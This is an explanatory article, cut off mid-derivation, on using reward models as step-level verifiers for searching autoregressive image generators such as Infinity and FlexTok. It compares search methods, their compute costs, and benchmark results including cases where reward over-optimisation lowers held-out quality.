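# Reward models as step-level verifiers in autoregressive image generation, and their over-optimisation

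## How is an image generated step by step, and what does a reward model score?

An autoregressive image generator is a neural network that produces an image as a sequence of discrete symbols, called tokens, choosing each token based on the ones before it. A reward model is a second network that takes an image, usually with the text prompt, and returns a number meant to predict how people would judge the image or whether it is correct. Because the generator works in steps, a program can call the reward model before the image is complete, drop low-scoring candidates and use the remaining computation on the rest. A scorer used this way during generation is called a verifier. The method improves images on several benchmarks, but it has a characteristic failure called over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the images get worse.

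Language models write text the same way, one token at a time, and much of the method comes from work on them. Diffusion models, the other main family of image generators, start with random noise over the whole canvas and gradually remove it. They adjust continuous values, whereas an autoregressive model picks tokens from a list.

### From pixels to tokens

A digital image is a grid of colour values with no natural set of discrete symbols, so a component called a tokenizer has to supply one. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the tokenizer of LlamaGen, a family of image generators that use the architecture of the language model Llama almost unchanged. An encoder shrinks the image by a factor of 16 in each direction, so a picture of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a 16 × 16 grid of vectors. A quantiser then replaces each vector with the number of the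 nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of 16,384 vectors. This produces a sequence of 256 whole numbers, which a decoder can turn back into pixels. A picture of 384 × 384 pixels needs 576 numbers and reconstructs noticeably better.

The generator learns which strings of numbers make pictures. Write the tokens as x = (x₁, …, x_T) and the prompt as c. The probability of the whole image is then a product:

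$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

Here x_{<t} stands for all tokens before position t. The formula is the chain rule of probability and holds exactly; the network learns to estimate each factor. If an image had three tokens, and the network gave the first a probability of 0.2, the second 0.5 given the first, and the third 0.1 given both, the image would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. To generate an image, the network computes a probability for every codebook entry, draws one entry, appends it and moves on to the next position.

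Different draws give different images for the same prompt, so a search can choose among them. There are about 10¹⁰⁷⁹ possible sequences of 256 tokens from a codebook of 16,384, too many to search exhaustively. The search therefore depends on the generator to propose a few plausible candidates and on the verifier to compare them.

### Four schemes of generation

The product formula does not fix what a token describes, or which tokens come first.

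LlamaGen generates the grid left to right and top to bottom, with one call of the network per token. Halfway through, it has generated only the upper half of the picture. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order and LlamaGen's tokenizer in a language model that can also answer questions about images and works at 384 × 384 pixels. It reports scores of 0.80 for its 7-billion-parameter model and 0.32 for LlamaGen on GenEval, a benchmark described below on which a perfect score is 1. The two models generate tokens in the same order but differ in size and training data, so generating row by row does not in itself stop a model from following a prompt.

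Masked parallel decoding predicts tokens across the whole grid at once. *Show-o* (Xie, Mao and colleagues, 2024) starts with 256 placeholders. In each round, it predicts a token for every placeholder, keeps the most confident predictions and puts placeholders back over the others. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, run it with 18 rounds, whereas a row-by-row model would need 256 calls for the same grid. Calling the procedure autoregressive is a little loose, since Xie and colleagues derive it as a simplified diffusion process on discrete tokens. Guo and colleagues use the term because each round builds on the tokens from earlier rounds, which is also the property that matters for search.

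Next-scale generation goes from low to high resolution. In Han, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infinity*, the tokenizer splits an image into a series of grids R₁, …, R_K. The first is tiny, and each later one is larger and holds corrections to the sum of the grids before it. The product formula carries over, with a whole grid in the place of a single token:

$$p(R_1, \dots, R_K \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(R_k \mid R_1, \dots, R_{k-1}, c)$$

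The network predicts all tokens of one grid together. Infinity needs 13 scales for an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025, *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*). Infinity also does not use a conventional codebook. Each token is a string of bits, and the network predicts each bit separately. With 32 bits there are about 4.3 billion possible tokens, and an ordinary classifier over them would need 8.8 trillion parameters. A mistake at a coarse scale spreads to all the finer ones, so Han and colleagues flip random bits during training to teach the network to repair earlier errors.

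*FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid with a sequence, encoding a 256 × 256-pixel image as up to 256 ordered tokens from a vocabulary of 64,000. The order comes from a training method called nested dropout, which draws a random number between 1 and 256 for each training image, deletes every token after that position and has the decoder rebuild the whole image from the rest. The first token always survives and the last rarely does, so the encoder learns to put the most useful information first, although the training doesn't specify what that information is. The early tokens come to hold the subject and rough layout, and the later ones the detail. The decoder, which is related to diffusion models, invents plausible detail where the tokens specify none, so any opening stretch of the sequence decodes to a complete-looking image. Eight tokens can be enough for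 a simple request such as "golden retriever". Decoding is slow, however, because each intermediate image takes several denoising passes.

For search, a step is any point in these processes where a program can decode the partial image and score it. A step may come after a token, a group of tokens or a scale.

### Learning a score from pairwise choices

Most reward models for images learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two images made for the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write as follows for a reward model r, a prompt c, a preferred image x_w and a rejected image x_l:

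$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over all pairs.

If image A scores 1.2 and image B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 times in 100. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the annotator picks A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the annotator picks B. In the second case, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. When annotators disagree, the best-fitting gap between the scores depends on how they split, and a gap of 1 fits best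 when about 73 in 100 prefer A.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Because both images in a pair share a prompt, the loss does not fix how scores for different prompts compare. If an image of a cat scores 1.5 and an image of a crowded street scores 0.9, this does not mean the cat image is better. This is harmless when a search compares candidates for a single prompt, but it is a reason for caution when averaging scores over many prompts.

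### The scorers in common use

CLIPScore is the oldest of the usual scorers and uses no human preferences. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions to place matching images and texts close together in a shared space. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Zhitong Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as 2.5 times the cosine similarity between image and prompt, or zero if the similarity is negative. A cosine of 0.32 therefore gives a score of 0.80. CLIP treats a text somewhat like a bag of words, so the score depends on which things the prompt mentions and largely not on how they relate. CLIP was also not trained to tell attractive images from ugly ones.

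*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model on human judgements of images made from real user prompts. Annotators rated the images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. A ranking of several images yields many comparison pairs, and two months of work on 8,878 prompts produced 136,892.

The makers of Pick-a-Pic, a web application that asked users to choose between two generated images, used those choices to train PickScore, a scorer built on CLIP. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) reports that the application gathered more than half a million images. HPSv2, the second Human Preference Score, was trained on a larger mixture of preference datasets. Zhitong Gao and colleagues consider it better than ImageReward and PickScore at assessing fine details in the prompt and consistency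 of style.

The LAION aesthetic predictor was trained on people's ratings of how attractive images are. It is not given the prompt, so an attractive photograph of the wrong object gets a high score. Training it on more of these ratings would not change that.

A vision-language model, meaning a language model that also takes images as input, can serve as a scorer without preference training. The program gives it the image and asks whether the image matches the prompt, and the score is the probability the model assigns to "yes". Guo and colleagues do this with LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model, both before and after fine-tuning it on 288,000 examples labelled yes or no. They built the prompts for those examples from GenEval's six templates and removed overlaps with the test prompts, but GenEval still tests the fine-tuned scorer on the kinds of prompts it was trained on. Such models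 are also slow. Riise and colleagues measured 500 milliseconds per image for LLaVA-OneVision against 25 for ImageReward, while the generator needed only 800 milliseconds to make an image.

A test by Su and colleagues shows most clearly how much these scorers miss. The scorer is given one image and two prompts, one correct and one wrong, so the image's beauty cannot affect the choice. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give 50. The first column is an ordinary preference test, in which the prompt is fixed and the scorer has to predict which image people chose. The last column averages eight tests of visual understanding, including the three in the columns before it.

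| Scorer | Human preference | Arrangement (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked for "yes" | 56.6 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 89.4 |

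The four older scorers perform close to chance when judging whether one object is above or beside another. They do much better at detecting which objects and attributes are present than at judging arrangement or number. When the wrong prompt adds an object or attribute that is not in the picture, ImageReward picks the right prompt 96.1% of the time. The vision-language model, by contrast, is strong on content but barely better than chance at predicting which image people like. Even the best scorer in the preference column disagrees with the annotators on about one pair in three.

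HPSv3 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in the last row, fine-tuned on more than a million preference pairs. It scores ten points higher than that model on human preference but almost thirteen points lower on visual understanding. Su and colleagues blame the data, because two images for one prompt usually differ in style, flaws and content at once, and a network can predict the human choice quite well from style alone.

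Su and colleagues still count CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 among the widely used reward models, though all four date from 2023 or earlier. Their comparison also includes HPSv3, which is newer and much larger. The generators used in search research are about as old. Zhitong Gao and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on FlexTok, Janus (the predecessor of Janus-Pro) and Infinity, among others.

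### Outcome and process reward models

A verifier has to work on pixels, while the search works on tokens. Zhitong Gao and colleagues put the two together as

$$g(x, c) = S(\mathrm{Dec}(x), c)$$

where Dec is the decoder and S the scorer. What x contains makes a difference. If it is a full sequence, S judges a finished image, and a reward model that scores only finished images is an outcome reward model (ORM). If x is an unfinished sequence, S judges whatever the decoder makes of it, and a reward model that scores such intermediate steps is a process reward model (PRM).

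The terms "outcome reward model" and "process reward model" come from research on mathematical reasoning in language models. Researchers first trained outcome reward models to judge complete solutions, then sampled many solutions to a problem and kept the one with the highest score. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues scored the individual steps and got better results, since a solution can go wrong at one identifiable line. Guo and colleagues applied the distinction to images. They ask their outcome model whether the finished picture represents the prompt accurately, and ask their process model nearly the same question, with a note that the picture is an intermediate one.

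The analogy is imperfect because a line of algebra can be judged right or wrong on its own, while a half-generated image may be blurred or missing its lower half simply because it is unfinished. ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor were all trained on finished images, so applying them at intermediate steps means using them as process reward models without training them for that task.

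### Benchmarks, proxy scores and over-optimisation

Three sets of prompts recur in the experiments. GenEval has 553 short prompts that test six skills: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and assigning the right colour to each of two objects. An object detector finds the objects in the image, CLIP classifies their colours, and simple rules decide whether the image passes. The skills differ greatly in difficulty, and Guo and colleagues report that Show-o scores 0.95 on single objects, 0.11 on position and 0.53 overall. T2I-CompBench tests spatial relations and the binding of colours, shapes and textures to objects. Riise and colleagues use its extended version, T2I-CompBench++. When they selected the best of 195 images for each prompt, selecting with LLaVA-OneVision scored 0.07 higher than selecting with ImageReward on spatial relations and 0.02 lower on each of the three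 kinds of binding, roughly as the table above suggests. DrawBench has 200 varied prompts, and Riise and colleagues judge the images generated from them with CLIPScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor.

The proxy score is the number that a search maximises. It stands in for what people want, which no program can measure directly. A held-out measure is an estimate of quality that the search did not use. It can be human ratings, a benchmark, or a different reward model. Some held-out measures are more independent of the proxy score than others. GenEval uses CLIP to recognise colours, so it is a weaker check on a search that maximised CLIPScore than on one that maximised the aesthetic score.

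Over-optimisation means raising the proxy score further while true quality, as estimated by held-out measures, falls. Papers also call it reward hacking or verifier hacking. It is a stronger claim than diminishing returns, where the score rises but quality stays level, and one misjudged picture is not enough to establish it. Suppose a search for "six keys on a table" uses the aesthetic predictor as its verifier. One candidate shows six keys in flat grey light, and another shows five keys in golden evening light. The predictor scores the second higher, so the search continues from it. The more candidates the search examines, the more likely it is to find a beautiful picture with the wrong number of keys.

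Riise and colleagues had Infinity generate images for the 200 DrawBench prompts using beam search, which keeps a few partial images at each scale and extends the best. The aesthetic predictor was the only verifier. The average aesthetic score rose from 6.06 without search to 7.38 with 195 images scored per prompt and 7.75 with 390. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69 and then 0.67. ImageReward, the other held-out scorer, showed no decline, going from 0.94 without search to 0.95 with 390 images.

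## How does a scorer steer generation at test time?

Search draws several candidates from the generator, scores them with the verifier and uses the scores to choose which to keep. The generator's weights don't change. Search methods differ in how strictly they select and in how early they run the verifier, which can be before the image is complete.

### Choosing among finished images

In best-of-N, the generator makes N complete images for one prompt from different random draws, the verifier scores each one, and the program returns the image with the highest score. The generator can make all N images in parallel, and the verifier scores only finished images, which are what most reward models were trained on. However, a candidate that goes wrong at the start takes as much computation as a good one.

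Returns also diminish. Riise and colleagues, who call the method random search, generated 500 images with the 2-billion-parameter Infinity model for each DrawBench prompt. For every k up to 500 they drew k of the images at random, noted the highest score and repeated this ten times. With ImageReward, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor alike, the average best score roughly followed

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le k} s_i\Big] \approx \alpha \log k + \beta$$

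where s_i is the score of image i, and α and β depend on the verifier. If this holds, every doubling of k adds the same amount, so going from 250 to 500 images gains no more than going from one to two. Their search results suggest that the formula is, if anything, generous for large k. With ImageReward as the verifier, the average score was 0.94 for a single image, 1.41 for the best of 54, 1.48 for the best of 195 and 1.52 for the best of 390. That is about 0.08 per doubling up to 54 images, but only 0.04 for the doubling from 195 to 390.

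### Selecting during generation

Greedy step-by-step selection runs the verifier before the image is finished. At each step, the program extends the current partial image in several ways, scores the versions and keeps the one with the highest score. It cannot go back, so an early choice that scored well may lead to a poor image.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial images. At each step, it extends each of k partial images in M ways, the verifier scores all kM candidates, and the search keeps the k best. Greedy selection is beam search with k = 1. Several of the kept candidates can extend the same partial image, so the beam may soon consist of variations on one picture.

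Zhitong Gao and colleagues keep five partial images and try ten next tokens for each. They score only after some tokens, and between these checks each partial image grows by ordinary sampling. At a check, the decoder turns the tokens so far into a picture, and the verifier scores it. With an ordered token sequence, these tokens decode directly into a whole picture. With a grid that the model fills row by row, the team pads the missing positions with zeros, so the verifier scores the top of a picture with filler below it.

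Lookahead search lets the verifier score a longer version of each candidate. The generator extends each candidate by L tokens, the verifier scores the result, and the program then discards the added tokens and keeps only the original prefix. If the added tokens reach the end of the sequence, the verifier scores finished images even though the program is choosing among unfinished ones. The score is still noisy because the continuation is a single sample from many possible ones, and a lucky sample can give a weak prefix a high score.

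The method Riise and colleagues call beam search is lookahead search in this sense. At each of Infinity's 13 scales, the program runs every candidate through the remaining scales to produce a complete image. The verifier scores these images, and the program keeps the prefixes, up to the current scale, whose images score highest. Their greedy method does the same but keeps only one prefix. Their results therefore show that selecting prefixes helps, but they are no evidence that a reward model can evaluate an unfinished image.

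### Resampling towards a tilted distribution

If beam search keeps five candidates, it discards the sixth even if its score is only slightly lower. Resampling selects candidates at random instead, favouring those with higher scores. It gives each partial image a weight that increases with its score, then draws the next set from the current one in proportion to those weights, with repeats allowed. High-scoring candidates tend to be copied and low-scoring ones dropped. The generator then continues each copy with new random draws.

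Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, developed a method of this kind for diffusion models, called Feynman-Kac steering. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *TTS-VAR*, applied a similar one to Infinity. Both aim to draw images from the distribution

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x \mid c)\, \exp\big(\lambda\, r(x, c)\big)$$

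where p is the generator's own distribution, r the reward model, and Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The number λ sets how strongly the reward tilts the distribution. Take two images that the generator is equally likely to produce, with scores of 1.5 and 1.0. At λ = 1 the better one becomes exp(0.5), or about 1.65 times, as likely as the other. At λ = 10 it becomes about 148 times as likely.

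At λ = 0, the generator is unchanged. As λ grows without limit, only the highest-scoring images remain. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) states this limit in terms of κ = 1/λ. Even then, an image that the generator could never produce still has zero probability.

The tilted distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem, as *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) points out. Among all distributions q, it maximises

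$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[r(x, c)\big] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p and is zero only when the two are equal. The expression equals (log Z − KL(q ‖ p*)) / λ, so it is largest when q equals p*. The smaller λ is, the more heavily the expression penalises departures from the generator.

Nobody can sample from p* directly, because Z is a sum over all possible images. Feynman-Kac steering approximates p* by generating a group of candidates and resampling them at several points. The product of a candidate's resampling weights over its whole history must equal exp(λr) for the finished image. The distribution of finished images then approaches p* as the group grows. One option is to weight each candidate by its highest score so far and correct for this at the end. Singhal and colleagues used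 this option with only four candidates, and with so few, the results depend heavily on whether early scores predict late ones.

An ideal score for an unfinished image would summarise the scores of all the finished images it might become. Singhal and colleagues describe how to estimate this by completing each candidate several times and taking the logarithm of the average of exp(r), where r is the reward for a completed image. This estimate is more reliable than one from a single lookahead, but each extra completion takes more computation. For most of their image experiments, they instead scored the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image, which takes less computation.

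The version for Infinity starts with 8N candidates at the coarse scales, which take little compute, and reduces them to N by the final scales. At two early scales it selects for varied layouts without using the reward. At scales 6 and 9 it decodes the partial images, scores them with ImageReward and samples which candidates to keep with weights exp(λr). No later step cancels these weights, so the condition on the product does not hold, and the formula for p* describes the method's aim more accurately than its output.

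The method still improves results. On GenEval, Chen and colleagues report 0.695 for plain Infinity, 0.736 for best-of-8, and 0.740 and 0.753 for their method with N = 2 and N = 8. N counts only the final images, so N = 2 means starting with sixteen candidates, but by their measurements the method still outperforms best-of-N with less than half the computation. When they varied λ with N = 4, the ImageReward score rose steadily from 1.36 at λ = 0.1 to 1.46 at λ = 10, while GenEval peaked at 0.747 with λ = 5 and then slipped to 0.744. They suggest that strict selection eliminates candidates that are only slightly behind and might have ended up best. A drop of 0.003 is too small to prove that, and with N = 2 both scores were still rising at λ = 10.

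### What the searches cost

Zhitong Gao and colleagues measure a search by its number of function evaluations (NFE), counting each sampled token and each verifier call as one. For T tokens and v checks, the formulas are

$$\text{best-of-}N:\; NT + N \qquad \text{beam}:\; Tk + v\,kM \qquad \text{lookahead}:\; Tk + v\,kM(1 + L)$$

The table applies them to an image of 256 tokens, with a beam of 5, 10 candidates for each partial image and 9 checks.

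| Method | What the verifier scores | Verifier calls | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | finished images | 50 | 256 × 50 + 50 = 12,850 |
| Beam search | decoded partial images | 450 | 256 × 5 + 9 × 50 = 1,730 |
| Lookahead by 32 tokens | partial images plus 32 tokens | 450 | 256 × 5 + 9 × 50 × 33 = 16,130 |

Beam search needs about 13% of the evaluations of best-of-50 because it carries only five sequences to the end. Lookahead loses this advantage because it generates 32 throwaway tokens for each of 450 candidates. The figure of 16,130 is slightly too high, since no tokens remain to be generated at the last check. With checks after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 tokens, the exact count is 14,530, which is still more than best-of-50 needs.

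The formulas don't capture running time, because they leave out the image decoding required before each verifier call. Beam search makes nine times as many of these calls as best-of-50. When Zhitong Gao and colleagues timed the methods with FlexTok, which has a slow decoder, generating tokens took most of the time in best-of-N, while decoding took most of it in beam and lookahead search once there were many verifier calls. A faster decoder would change how the methods rank by running time, but not the numbers in the table.

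Scoring time was negligible in those tests, but it depends on the verifier. Riise and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds per image for CLIPScore and 500 for LLaVA-OneVision. Scoring 195 images one after another therefore takes less than 3 seconds with CLIPScore and about 98 seconds with LLaVA-OneVision. Infinity could generate another 120 images in those 98 seconds.

Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, object that most research on search ignores the verifier's compute. They timed best-of-N with SANA-Sprint, a diffusion model that makes an image in one step, and a multimodal language model as the verifier. Generating and scoring took 277 milliseconds for one candidate and 1,662 for six. Their alternative verifier works on the generator's internal activations, so the image doesn't have to be finished and decoded. With it, the process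 takes 102 milliseconds for one candidate (63% less) and 767 for six (54% less). With a generator this fast, verification takes up a large part of the total time, so counting only the generator's passes would miss most of the difference.

Evaluation counts from different papers are not comparable either. Riise and colleagues count one evaluation for each scale that Infinity generates and none for the verifier, even though an evaluation predicts a single token at the first scale and 4,096 at the last.

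### What search gained on Infinity

Riise and colleagues' medium-sized search keeps three prefixes and extends each in five ways, so it completes 15 images at each of 13 scales, or 195 images. Generating these independently would take 195 × 13 = 2,535 passes through the model. In the search, each candidate reuses the scales it shares with its parent, so a candidate needs 13 passes at the first scale, 12 at the second, and only one at the last. These sum to 91, and with 15 candidates at each scale, the search takes 15 × 91 = 1,365 passes, 46% fewer than independent generation.

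The saving in computation must be smaller, though, because the search reuses mostly coarse scales, which need the least computation. It runs the finest scale, which needs the most, 195 times, as often as independent generation does, and it also decodes and scores 195 images.

The search makes better use of those images. With ImageReward as the verifier, the final score was 1.48 for best-of-195, 1.58 for greedy selection and 1.59 for beam search. With 390 images, the scores were 1.52, 1.62 and 1.68. Selecting prefixes therefore accounts for most of the gain, and keeping more than one helps noticeably only with the larger budget. Riise and colleagues also tried giving more candidates to the scales at which scores varied most. This used 40% more evaluations than spreading the same 130 candidates evenly, and raised ImageReward only from 1.54 to 1.55.

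The search maximised these scores, so benchmarks are better evidence about the images. On GenEval, beam search raised the overall score from 0.67 to 0.83. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.97 for images with two objects, from 0.60 to 0.85 for counting, from 0.25 to 0.51 for position, from 0.55 to 0.74 for assigning colours to objects, and from 0.85 to 0.90 for colours. The score for single objects was already 1.00.

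Riise and colleagues do not say which verifier guided this search. Chen and colleagues, who used ImageReward on the same model, improved the position score only from 0.20 to 0.22. The jump to 0.51 suggests that the verifier here was LLaVA-OneVision, apparently in the version that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on GenEval's prompt templates. If so, part of the gain comes from using a verifier trained for this benchmark.

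In Riise and colleagues' tests on T2I-CompBench++, the choice of verifier affected spatial and counting scores more than the choice between best-of-195 and beam search. With LLaVA-OneVision as the verifier, the spatial score rose from 0.26 without search to 0.35 with best-of-195 and 0.36 with beam search, while the counting score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 and 0.67. With ImageReward, beam search reached only 0.30 on spatial relations and 0.62 on counting.

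### Searching with diffusion models

In diffusion models, the usual deterministic sampler turns a given starting noise into one particular image, so the program can search over noises. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong et al., 2025) presents a framework that can pair any verifier with any of three search algorithms. Random search is best-of-N over starting noises. Zero-order search begins with one noise, generates images from several others at a fixed small distance from it, moves to the one whose image scores best, and repeats. Search over paths denoises a few candidates part of the way, adds fresh noise to make variants of each, denoises these a little further and keeps the best. Here the verifier scores an estimate of the clean image.

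Ma and colleagues tested random search, zero-order search and search over paths on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. Each method had 2,880 denoising passes per prompt, enough for 96 complete images at 30 passes each. With ImageReward as the verifier, the DrawBench score rose from 0.97 to 1.58 with random search, 1.50 with zero-order search and 1.49 with search over paths. A language model that graded the images also ranked random search first. Ma and colleagues explain that random search covers the whole space of noises, while the other two use their passes to improve a few mediocre starting points.

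By contrast, selecting prefixes beat best-of-N on Infinity. Riise and colleagues attribute the difference to discrete tokens, which they say allow early pruning and reuse of computation. They support this with a comparison in which the small model outperforms the large one.

### Do discrete tokens explain the advantage?

In their comparison on T2I-CompBench++, Infinity with beam search scores higher than FLUX with search in all six categories, and its average gain over no search is 0.11, against 0.06 for FLUX. But the FLUX figures match Ma and colleagues' results for an ensemble verifier, which averages the rankings of ImageReward, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor. The Infinity figures use LLaVA-OneVision as the verifier. In Ma and colleagues' tests, FLUX scored higher in every category with ImageReward alone than with the ensemble. The table shows the published comparison beside results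 with ImageReward for both models.

| Model | Verifier | Search | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Counting | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | none | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1-dev | ensemble | best-of-64 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | ImageReward | best-of-64 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Infinity-2B | none | none | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
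| Infinity-2B | LLaVA-OneVision | beam, 195 images | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Infinity-2B | ImageReward | beam, 195 images | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Infinity-2B | ImageReward | best-of-195 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

With ImageReward as the verifier for both models, FLUX leads on spatial relations and counting, and the average gains are 0.09 for Infinity with beam search and 0.07 for FLUX. Infinity is still competitive on the other four categories, which is notable for a model a sixth the size of FLUX. However, these gains do not support the claim that search helps Infinity, the discrete model, twice as much as it helps FLUX.

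Results on DrawBench are similar. Infinity with beam search scored 1.59 on ImageReward with 195 images and 1.68 with 390, while FLUX with random search scored 1.58 with 96. When Infinity also used random search, it scored 1.48 and 1.52, below FLUX even with more images to choose from, so beam search accounts for its lead.

The compute budgets of Infinity and FLUX are hard to match. Riise and colleagues report 46% fewer evaluations in a sentence of their introduction about the diffusion model, but that figure compares beam search with random search on Infinity. Against FLUX, the reduction is 29% on T2I-CompBench++ and 53% on DrawBench. Neither figure is a good measure of computation saved, since a pass through the 12-billion-parameter FLUX and a pass for one of Infinity's scales take different amounts of work, as Riise and colleagues acknowledge.

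The best evidence for selecting prefixes comes from a comparison within one model, Infinity, where beam search beats random search with the same verifier and number of images. This comparison does not show that discrete tokens are the reason. Singhal and colleagues found a similar result in diffusion models, which have no tokens. With four candidates each, resampling partway through generation beat best-of-4 on GenEval for all four versions of Stable Diffusion they tested, though the margins were small (for example, 0.629 to 0.617 for version 2.1). Early pruning evidently does not require a discrete vocabulary.

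Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation for FLUX in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*. FLUX usually runs with a deterministic sampler, so every copy of a half-finished image ends as the same picture. Creating variants requires either adding noise and removing it again or switching to a random sampler. In their test, the random sampler scored clearly lower than the deterministic one, even with three times as many steps. Either method can lose more than the search gains, which would explain why best-of-N is so hard to beat on this type of model.

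Pruning needs no variants, and it works there. Yu and colleagues start with many noise samples, score estimates of the clean images at several points during generation, and drop the lowest-scoring candidates. Using as much compute as generating six complete images, their full method improved on plain FLUX by about twice as much as the best existing method did. The full method also includes a technique for making candidates more diverse and reward models adapted to noisy images, so pruning explains only part of the improvement.

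Discrete tokens are not sufficient either. On a model that generates a grid of discrete tokens row by row, Zhitong Gao and colleagues got better results from best-of-N than from beam search with similar compute, which they attribute to the order of the tokens. Chen and colleagues even consider Infinity's tokens a handicap because they never change once sampled, whereas a diffusion model can still correct an early mistake.

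Infinity makes a fresh random choice at every step, whereas FLUX with its usual sampler does not. A program can therefore continue the same prefix in several ways and reuse the computation already done on it. A model that sampled continuous values one step at a time could allow the same, so the advantage probably comes more from branching with little extra compute than from discreteness.

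## Can a reward model be trained to judge an unfinished image?

Lookahead search avoids judging unfinished images by completing each one first, which takes a lot of extra computation. Guo and colleagues instead trained a vision-language model on unfinished images from Show-o, the generator that fills in a whole grid of tokens over 18 rounds. The study also appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, as *Let's Verify and Reinforce Image Generation Step by Step* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The resulting process reward model barely improved on using no search. A more selective design, the Potential Assessment Reward Model (PARM), beat both the process model and an outcome model. The experiments don't show how much of PARM's lead comes from judging unfinished images.

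### Labels for finished images

All the verifiers in the study start from LLaVA-OneVision, which scores an image by the probability it gives to "yes". When used as an outcome model, it scores 20 finished images, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.

To build the 288,000 "yes" and "no" examples for fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 list 200 countable everyday objects with colours and put them into GenEval's templates, which gave 13,000 prompts. Show-o then made about 50 images per prompt at a high temperature, which makes its random draws more varied.

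Guo and colleagues state in the first version of the paper and in the conference version that they labelled the images with GenEval's own evaluation metric. A later revision omits this statement and names no other source. The labels therefore came from a program rather than from people, and "yes" means that an image passes GenEval's checks, not that it looks good.

### Labels for unfinished images

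GenEval's metric cannot check a picture that is still mostly blur, so the process model needed a different kind of label. Guo and colleagues borrowed a method from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which labelled each step of a written mathematical solution without human annotators. A language model completed the solution several times from that step, and the final answers were checked.

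Show-o generates an image for a prompt, and the program saves the partial image after each of the 18 rounds. To label the partial image from round i, Show-o continues it four times through the remaining 18 − i rounds, with different random draws. The partial image gets the label "yes" if any of the four finished images passes, and "no" otherwise.

The paper gives the size of the resulting set as 10,000 examples in one place and 300,000 in another. The larger number is more plausible, because 13,000 prompts with 18 partial images each would give 234,000. If the 18 images come from a single run, as the description suggests, the set rarely contains two candidates for the same prompt at the same round, even though the verifier must compare such candidates during a search.

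### What does "any of four" estimate?

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets out two ways to turn K continuations into a label. Applied to images, with z_k = 1 if continuation k passes and z_k = 0 if it fails, they are

$$y_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k \le K} z_k \qquad\qquad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

Guo and colleagues use the hard label with K = 4. Suppose each continuation of a partial image passes with probability p. The soft label equals p on average. The hard label is "yes" with probability

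$$P(y_{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^4$$

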